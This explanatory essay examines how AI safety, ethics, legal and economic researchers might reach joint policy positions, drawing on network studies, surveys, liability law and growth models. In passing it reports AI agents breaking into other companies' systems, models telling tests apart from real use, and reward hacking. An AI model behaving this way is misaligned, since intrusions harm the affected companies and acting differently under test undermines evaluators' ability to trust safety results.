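# How AI safety researchers from computer science, law, economics and philosophy try to form a shared policy voice

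## What would it mean for AI safety researchers to speak with one voice?

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, which may come from misuse, accidents, or a system that its operators can no longer control. Philosophers raised many of the field's founding questions, computer scientists do most of its technical work, and lawyers and economists study what governments and companies can do about the risks. Many of these researchers want to speak to governments with a shared policy voice, which means that researchers from several disciplines jointly state what governments should know or do.

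Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines far more capable than people could cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned part of that worry into an engineering agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. Another was scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising work that people cannot easily check.

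AI ethics, the neighbouring field, grew out of critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics. Its researchers work on fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI systems in use. If a hiring tool ranked women below equally qualified men, a safety researcher would tend to ask what was wrong with the training objective, while an ethics researcher would ask whose past decisions went into the data and who is accountable for the result. Both groups criticise unconstrained AI development, so a joint position that leaves one of them out draws on only part of the expertise on what AI can do to people.

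Most of the joint positions since 2023 concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, which accompanied the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, applied the term to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. At the time, these were mainly the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Because the term's scope changes as the technology advances, a 2023 position on frontier AI now covers systems that its supporters had not seen when they signed it.

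### What each discipline brings

Computer scientists test AI systems, for example through uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with an AI model and with, say, only the internet. The difference estimates marginal risk, the risk that the system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result does not show that the models are dangerous, but a reassuring result would be hard to trust too, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

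Lawyers ask who owes a duty to whom, who pays when someone breaches it, and what a regulator may demand. Scarcella and Merken (2026), in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, set out the questions that arose after AI agents (systems that pursue tasks with little human oversight) from OpenAI broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three other companies. The agents themselves did not break the law. According to LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, demanding that AI agents obey the law is at present a bit like demanding it of cows, because the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons.

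Responsibility must then fall on people and companies. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts can often assign it without examining the inside of a model: if a self-driving car runs a red light, the circumstances alone may establish fault. Such claims fall under tort law, which lets people sue for harm that others have caused them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as the default way the United States governs frontier AI development. Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, but regulators can ask for information earlier. The developers that signed the European Union's code of practice for AI have committed to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

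Economists study incentives, jobs and growth. A developer bears only part of the cost of the harm its systems might do, so it has little reason to spend money protecting everyone else. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, this would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending lowers the risk. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified.

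*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, examines the same trade-off. It finds that if advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, a benevolent planner with moderate risk aversion and a 3% discount rate should accept a one-off, immediate gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The paper also finds that such a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the danger, even at the lowest probabilities that AI experts give. This is far more than Jones's 1%, probably in part because the 10% removes the danger with certainty, whereas Jones allows for spending that may not work.

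Jones's result holds even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. Whether it should count is a question for philosophers, and no experiment will settle it. They also work on how to reason under deep uncertainty, when people can list the possible outcomes but have no agreed way to put probabilities on them. Much of this work consists in taking arguments apart. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) does so with the claim that human frailty is the real problem. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.) The argument runs like this:

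1. AI can pose an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. So reducing the relevant frailties would reduce or remove the risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway, quite apart from AI.
4. If all that is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The paper treats the last step as open to debate. A reader can accept every earlier step and still think the remaining danger deserves its own budget. Laying out the argument this way narrows the dispute over whether the risk is real to a disagreement about one premise.

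### Assessments, statements of concern and support for a measure

People who want researchers to speak with one voice may have different things in mind. One is a shared assessment of what is known, and how well. The *International AI Safety Report* is the main example. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues acknowledge that contributors differ on how fast capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will prove adequate. They still describe a high degree of convergence on core findings, including that risk management is improving but insufficient. They make no policy recommendations, and they state in a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

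A statement of concern tells governments that something deserves their attention. *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, signed by the British Academy and the UK's three other national academies, calls for systems to mitigate both the immediate effects of AI on lives and livelihoods and longer-term worries about existential risk. It endorses comprehensive safety standards but names no law, regulator or budget. A historian and an engineer can both sign it without discussing what the standards should contain.

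Supporting a particular measure commits people to much more. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which since 2013 has sought an international ban on weapons that select and kill targets autonomously. Many AI researchers joined, and about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter on the subject by the time Belfield wrote. The campaign had put the weapons on the agenda of international arms negotiations but had not obtained the ban.

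The word "consensus" is confusing because it can refer to several stages of work on evidence. A team that runs an uplift study generates evidence. A panel that collects and weighs many studies for others to use does evidence synthesis. Scientific consensus is general agreement among the experts in a field. It grows out of accumulated evidence, so a panel can report it but cannot create it by publishing. Sometimes an honest panel has to report that there is no consensus. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, for example, list possible futures for 2030, from a plateau in AI progress to dramatic acceleration, and rule none of them out.

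Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use "consensus" to mean agreement on which problems most need research. Over 100 contributors from 13 countries took part, including employees of competing AI companies and of government safety institutes. They call the result a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It does recommend where research money and effort should go, but rivals can easily accept this because, by the contributors' own account, agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what is learned puts them at little or no competitive disadvantage. A law that delayed their products would be harder for them to accept.

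Agreement gets harder as a position moves from describing the world to changing it. Tests of whether AI models could help novices make biological weapons are an example. Researchers could state, as an assessment, that several companies could not rule out that their models would give such help. Anyone who has looked at the test results can accept this, whatever their politics. If researchers instead issued a statement of concern that governments should make this danger a priority, each signatory would have to rank it against other dangers. Roytburg and Miller report a common objection, the "distraction argument", that focusing on improbable catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that already fall on marginalised people.

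Researchers who accept the same finding could still disagree about a bill based on it, such as one that forbids release until an independent tester has ruled out the danger. A computer scientist may doubt that any test can rule it out. A lawyer will want to know which regulator could stop a release and what standard of proof "ruled out" implies. An economist may object that users would switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues place 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A philosopher may ask how small a chance of mass death justifies withholding a useful technology.

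Small disagreements add up when a bill depends on several claims. If it depends on five independent claims and 90% of researchers accept each one, only about 59% accept all five (0.9⁵). This is only an illustration, since real opinions are not independent and people do support bills whose reasoning they only partly share. But it helps show how a field with wide agreement on the facts can split over a law.

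Joint positions predate the current wave of concern. Belfield records a January 2015 open letter on safe and beneficial AI, with over 8,000 signatures, and the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which several thousand AI researchers signed. Joint positions became frequent after 2023. A call for a moratorium on the largest AI experiments and a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction both appeared that year, and the governments at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park initiated the *International AI Safety Report*. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Scientific meetings in Singapore produced agreed research priorities in 2025 and 2026, and the United Nations now has its own scientific panel. Unlike an open letter, some of these positions are issued repeatedly and can be revised as the evidence changes.

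### Haas's four conditions

In his *Introduction* to an issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) explained when governments should treat experts who agree with one another as a single source of advice, and scholars have since applied his idea to AI. He called such a group an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need there. Its members may come from several disciplines, as long as they meet four conditions.

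1. They share values. Common beliefs about what is right or worth protecting give them a reason to act. Two researchers who both want to prevent extinction and discrimination may still fail here if they disagree about which comes first.
2. They share causal beliefs. They agree on what produces the problem, and therefore on how a given policy would lead to a given outcome.
3. They share tests of validity. They use the same standards, which they set among themselves, to decide what counts as knowledge in their domain.
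4. They share a policy aim. They direct their professional skill at a common set of problems, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will gain from it.

The conditions separate an epistemic community from groups that resemble it. Economists as a whole are a profession, with common methods but no common set of values. Keynesian economists who contribute systematically to particular projects can form an epistemic community within that profession. Members of an interest group want the same thing but do not share an account of causes. In the international management of whaling, Haas distinguishes the scientists who studied whales from both the managers of the whaling industry and the environmental campaigners. He also distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond to anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community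 would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. This standard is demanding, and it is hard to apply to AI because the evidence that could refute a belief about future systems may not arrive for years.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee influence. Governments turn to such experts mainly when they are uncertain, often after a crisis. Some want to understand a problem. Haas observes that others want support for a policy they have already chosen, and someone to share the blame if it fails.

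Belfield thought in 2020 that the AI community fitted the description. He counted researchers, engineers, students and campaigners as members, and said they had strong shared causal beliefs, shared notions of validity and common policy projects. He relied on a record of campaigns, which is better evidence of what people did together than of what they believed. He expected their influence to narrow as the terms of debate became fixed and the subject became more political, and he left open whether they would remain cohesive.

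In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues studied a smaller group, the part of AI safety with roots in effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to the far future when deciding what to do now. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed the group's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions and found an epistemic community whose close networks and common jargon helped it gain influence. They also saw a risk of monoculture, in which members come to think alike and outsiders have little chance to correct them.

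The answer depends a good deal on who counts as an AI safety researcher. A small circle that reads the same forums can meet Haas's four conditions fairly easily, but a government that consults it hears from few people. Including lawyers, economists and ethics researchers broadens the expertise behind the position but makes each condition harder to meet.

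## How separate are the research communities?

Researchers have measured the gap between AI safety and AI ethics more closely than the other disciplinary gaps that a shared position has to bridge. Roytburg and Miller measured it by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve computing conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "labor rights". Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

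Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. By this measure, 44.6% of papers were pure safety, 45.9% were pure ethics and only 9.5% were mixed. They then labelled each author in the same way, by combining the scores of that author's papers.

### Who writes papers with whom

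Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, which links authors who have written a paper together, it is measured as the share of links that join two members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1% among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. They don't report the figure expected by chance, but a rough calculation from the percentages they give for each side puts it at about 51%. At first glance, researchers seem to strongly prefer co-authors from their own side.

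Some of this preference comes from how authors are labelled, though. When a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write a paper together, it counts towards both authors' labels and makes the two look more alike. Two co-authors can never be purely safety and purely ethics, because their joint paper would have to be both. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one side. But their percentages are consistent only if they counted two groups with some collaborations between them, so they must have placed mixed authors on one side or the other. Comparing the result with randomly shuffled labels does not correct for the labelling effect, because shuffling also removes the similarity that a joint paper creates. The 83.1% figure therefore probably overstates the real preference, but the published figures do not show by how much.

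Mixed authors make up 51.0% of authors with two or more papers, compared with 27.0% who are purely safety and 22.0% who are purely ethics. This doesn't prove that half the field belongs to both communities, because the safety list includes common words such as "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency", so a paper can easily contain words from both. Still, the large mixed share suggests that the two communities are not completely separate.

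Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between pairs of authors, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs connect, modestly below the 21.5% expected if the field labels were random. Ethics researchers are even less connected to one another, at 15.0%, while the figure for safety researchers is 23.6%. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of a randomly chosen ethics colleague. Within seven steps, 33.8% of cross-field pairs connect, compared with an average of 34.8% within the two fields, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

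Roytburg and Miller claim that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but they still lay on 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. Prolific authors lie on most of the short paths between any two groups in a co-authorship network. The abstract also claims that 5% of papers account for over 85% of bridging connections. That claim seems to rest on a table about authors rather than papers, in which the top 5% lie on 88.1% of the paths, and 86.4% after shuffling.

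The fragility of these links also reveals very little about safety and ethics in particular. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero. It also fell to zero in the shuffled network and in a third network whose connections they had rewired at random, so the drop mostly reflects how networks with a few very busy authors behave.

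Roytburg and Miller's study covers only computing conferences. Lawyers, economists and philosophers publish much of their work in their own journals, so the study can hardly show how far they are from computer scientists or from one another. Its keyword lists also put "AI regulation" and "job automation" under ethics, so a lawyer or economist who did appear would tend to count as an ethics researcher, whatever their allegiance. The study leaves out preprints, where much new safety research first appears.

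### Shared problems and separate ones

Researchers who never write together may still be working on the same things. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for such overlaps in 3,555 papers, which they sorted by source into an ethics set and a safety set. The ethics set contains everything published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences. The safety set combines an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work with papers, including preprints, from 35 prominent safety labs and individual researchers. One of the two researchers then labelled each paper with the risks it addresses and the remedies it proposes, using categories from both fields.

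They found a good deal of common ground, though the two fields usually come to a problem with different questions:

| Shared problem | What ethics researchers mostly study | What safety researchers mostly study |
|---|---|---|
| Models that people cannot interpret | Explanations of automated decisions that are missing, inappropriate or impossible to act on | How a model works internally, so that people can monitor and control it |
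| Poor benchmarks | Whether outcomes are fair | Weak performance, misuse and capabilities that escape control |
| Inadequate governance | Liability and accountability | Robustness and reliability throughout a system's life |
| Undocumented training data | Intellectual property, and illegal or abusive content | What the model memorises, and how well it generalises |
| Data that differ from the training data | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |

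Other problems belong almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers study racial disparities, facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers, data collected without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot contest. Safety researchers study self-improving agents, collusion between AI systems, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. The remedies also differ. Safety papers rarely include methods that involve the affected public in design, and most work on reverse-engineering a model's internal circuits does not appear in the ethics papers.

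The overlap on governance matters most for policy, since both fields want audits and better documentation. That agreement could break down once someone has to write the rule, because an audit to establish who is liable for a discriminatory decision needs different records from one that checks whether a model resists attack. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work in which methods for reducing toxic speech biased a language model against marginalised groups.

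Do researchers in one field discuss what the other is doing? To find out, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. One measured how substantively it engages with the other field's positions, the other how far it integrates ideas from both. They then sorted the papers into four modes:

- Disengagement: the paper does not seriously engage with the other field. This covers 95.4% of papers.
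- Compartmentalised coexistence (72 papers): it places the two fields' concerns side by side without working through the disagreements between them.
- Critical bridging (59 papers): it engages with the other field's positions and looks for ways to combine the two.
- Radical confrontation (32 papers): it challenges the other field's framing outright.

The 95.4% figure is less serious than it sounds, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can only show that a paper doesn't discuss the other field. A researcher who has found a faster way to detect tampered training data has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. The scores are also rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their first scores agreed only moderately with the model's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38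 for integration (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). These values rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the later figures are less independent.

The 163 papers that do engage with the other field are more informative about what a joint position could contain. Of the 59 critical bridging papers, 30.51% address normative and moral reasoning, compared with 9.87% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 addresses robustness against attack, which a fifth of disengaged papers cover. In these papers, researchers from both fields largely agree that competition between developers undermines precautions, but differ mainly on whether anyone could make cooperation credible and enforceable. Public oversight comes up in 13 of the 38 bridging safety papers but only 1 of the 21 bridging ethics papers.

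Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the communities but warn against turning real differences into a "false consensus". They argue that some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values, which a healthy field should preserve. They ask for a shared vocabulary that separates empirical disputes from conflicts of value. A joint statement that followed this advice would record which kind of disagreement remains. A statement that lists biased hiring and loss of control in one sentence can attract signatures from both fields while hiding the signatories' different funding priorities.

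How separate the communities are depends partly on how AI safety is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. On that view, much of AI ethics is already AI safety, but they point out that the view is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations tend to describe their field. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing systems could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds an AI that escapes control. This argument gives safety researchers a reason to care about present harms, although ethics researchers may well reply that discrimination matters whether or not it contributes to extinction.

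### How AI safety grew its own institutions

The fields also have different histories, and money played a large part in the history of AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) describes the field around 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was paying for much of its growth. His FTX Future Fund made grants to organisations, researchers and media projects connected with effective altruism and longtermism. The fund dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

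Ahmed and colleagues use an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how the community brought in new members. She joins a reading group, finds the online forums, and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. She never needs a university department to approve of the ideas. People who took this route ended up in companies, universities and policy organisations, which gave the community a continuing say in public debate.

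Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to be released from teaching. The professors saw this as just another grant, she said, and did not look into the ideas behind it. Others told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

Her study appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose co-editor Jenna Burrell says that "AI ethics" may be the right label for her own circle. The study is therefore partly one field's account of a neighbouring field. That doesn't make it wrong, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that equivalent research on the AI ethics community is largely lacking. Such research could show, for example, which funders and career paths hold that community together.

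The description of a field dominated by a few donors may also be out of date. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy in the field around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere began to pay for research. A forum post is weak evidence for a claim about a whole field's finances. The intellectual separation may have lasted longer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own ecosystem outside academia, avoiding its problems but perhaps also losing some of its strengths.

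### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most common complaint about AI safety's influence is that it is a distraction, though critics differ in how strongly they argue this. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. A UK House of Lords committee was milder. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch, which works on present harms, concedes more to the safety side. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives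 when highly capable models already need governing.

Safety researchers have their own complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. They object that ethics researchers ask for "justice" or "inclusivity", which an engineer cannot easily turn into a change to a model or its training. An ethics researcher could answer that some remedies lie in law or in deciding not to deploy a system, and that an engineer is the wrong person to ask for those.

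*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs one version of the distraction argument in steps:

1. Talk of existential risk has certain effects, among them more hype about AI and more investment in it.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

Both premises are open to challenge. The release of ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the worry about extinction, the reverse of the order the argument needs. Even if talk of extinction did bring in money, the argument would still need evidence that the money drew attention away from present harms. The same analysis gives more support to a worry about technology executives, who certainly could draw attention away from current harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. It is less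 clear that talk of extinction made them prominent.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument by experiment. They ran three online surveys between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants in the three treatment groups each saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about either existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

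Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact each would have. The existential headlines raised fears of catastrophe, increasing ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, participants who had read about it rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of a distraction effect. In the third study, the rise was 0.12 points and was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses (they had registered 69 across the three studies). In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones,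 and more likely to do so.

One contrary result came from the second study, in which the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third study found a change of +0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests the earlier drop was noise. The third study was not an exact repeat, however, because its participants rated all the statements, while those in the second rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

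The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper is stronger than its results, which they summarize as no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further, saying the experiment showed that the distraction claim is untrue.

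The experiment measured how people answered a survey after reading five headlines, so it could not show what months of alarming coverage do. The distraction argument, as Roytburg and Miller state it, is also about funding and talent as well as attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A newspaper reader can worry about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose, and so does a funder with a fixed budget. Finding out whether existential risk has taken anything away from present harms in such institutions would require comparing hearings, grants and regulators' staffing before and after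 2023.

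## What does each discipline count as evidence of AI risk?

Haas's four conditions for an epistemic community include shared tests of validity. Computer scientists, lawyers, economists and philosophers learn different tests, so careful readers from these fields can disagree about whether the same study shows a risk.

### Computer science

Computer scientists trust tests that others can repeat. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare many models. They also accept demonstrations, because a single reproducible case shows that a model can do something dangerous, even if it is weak evidence of how often the model would do it. They tend to distrust anecdotes, results that depend on one lucky prompt, and predictions that nobody can test.

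Incident reports are harder to classify. An incident involves real systems and real victims, so nobody can dismiss it as artificial, but researchers did not choose its conditions and usually can't repeat it. Policy bodies use incidents as evidence anyway. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI about the loss of human control. The brief draws its evidence from the break-in at Hugging Face.

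Computer scientists' main worry about their own tests is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. They found recurring problems in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers, and concluded that these problems undermine claims based on the scores. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). In the other papers, readers can't easily tell whether the difference between scores of, say, 82 and 80 is more than noise.

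*EvalSafetyGap* also distinguishes several kinds of validity. Suppose a benchmark asks virology questions to measure how much a model could help someone misuse biology. It has content validity if the questions cover the skills needed for misuse. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of something else, such as general knowledge. It has predictive validity if a high score predicts what happens when people use the model. A benchmark can give consistent scores and still lack all of these kinds of validity.

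*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. The paper is meant to strengthen safety evaluation, but it acknowledges that its findings could help people who argue against it. A computer scientist who publishes a flaw in a test expects someone to fix it, but a company that dislikes the test may cite the flaw as a reason to drop it.

Standards for testing AI with human participants are less settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says the evaluation of advanced AI has "virtually no established standards of best practice". Even "uplift" has no agreed meaning. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK's AI safety institute asks whether AI could help bad actors carry out harmful tasks. If students write better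 essays with a chatbot, that counts as uplift only under RAND's definition.

### Law

Lawyers usually start with a particular injury. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable harm. The evidence consists of documents, testimony, logs and expert opinion about that case. Courts are wary of speculation, and people can rarely claim damages for a risk that has not yet injured anyone.

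The amount of proof the law requires depends on the proceeding. In an American civil case, the claimant generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If a jury thought it 60% likely that a chatbot's design caused an injury, that would be enough to establish causation in a civil case but far too little in a criminal one. An agency writing a safety rule has to justify it with the evidence it has collected, but usually doesn't have to prove that the danger has already hurt a particular person.

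AI makes the civil standard harder to meet. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the complexity of AI systems can hide the details of a mistake, so a claimant who was wronged can't prove negligence. Courts had a similar problem with manufactured goods in the mid-twentieth century and responded with strict product liability, which reduces or removes the need to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

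The European Union has gone further with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI systems and will replace the old directive on 9 December 2026, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But courts must presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Courts also presume a defect when the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, according to Altius' *The new Product Liability Directive*. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

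A court might conclude that a model is unsafe because its developer lost the logs, but a computer scientist would not. *Acting with AI* (2026) defends the court's kind of reasoning, arguing that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging, and that inadequate records can shift the burden of proof. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by recording as little as possible.

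Courts can find causation even where scientists have not agreed on it, since a judge has to decide the case and can't wait for better data as a scientist can. Mondaq describes a 2017 vaccine case, *Sanofi Pasteur*, in which the EU's highest court let national judges infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent indications, without a scientific consensus.

Lawyers also argue by analogy to earlier cases. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman's mental health and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers relied on design features such as infinite scroll rather than on what other users posted. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, reports that families are now making much the same argument against AI companies over their chatbots. The verdict shows that the argument can persuade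 a jury, but it does not bind other courts, and both companies say they will appeal.

Some of the best-known AI cases will never produce a ruling. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the two companies settled five cases, including one over the death of a teenager in Florida. The companies did not admit liability, according to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. Lawyers therefore can't cite these cases as findings that a chatbot caused a death, though researchers may count them as incidents.

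### Economics

Economists look for causal estimates, which compare what happened with a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. They distrust simple correlations because, for example, firms that grow faster after adopting AI may already have been growing faster before. When the data they need do not exist, they build formal models, stating their assumptions as equations and deriving what follows. They can use a model to find which assumptions most affect its results, though not to prove that those assumptions are true.

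The two approaches have reached very different conclusions about AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu combined estimates of how many tasks AI could affect with the savings that experiments had found on individual tasks. He concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. The effect in any one year would be hard to notice.

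Other economists model AI that automates research, in which new ideas improve AI, which then produces more ideas. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys these models and finds that the results depend on bottlenecks, on how ideas are produced, and on how easily machines can replace other inputs. If people still had to do a tenth of the work in every research project, research would become at most ten times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly. Explosive growth also requires the bottlenecks to ease, and the survey describes the conditions for it as demanding.

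Current productivity figures don't settle this dispute. The same survey describes the "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt a new technology first invest heavily in reorganising themselves. Official statistics miss this investment, so measured productivity can look weak for years before it rises. Poor figures today are therefore consistent with both Acemoglu's view and the early part of a J-curve.

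Charles Jones, whose work on spending to reduce existential risk appeared in the opening section, has also modelled when the growth from AI is worth a risk of extinction. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a society can use an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but brings a yearly extinction risk *δ*. It can stop at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. If it stops after *T* years, its expected welfare is

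e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

the probability of surviving multiplied by the welfare, *u*, that people get from their new level of consumption. The society does best to stop when δ × v = g, where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In other words, it should continue as long as another year's growth is worth more than another year's risk. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption.

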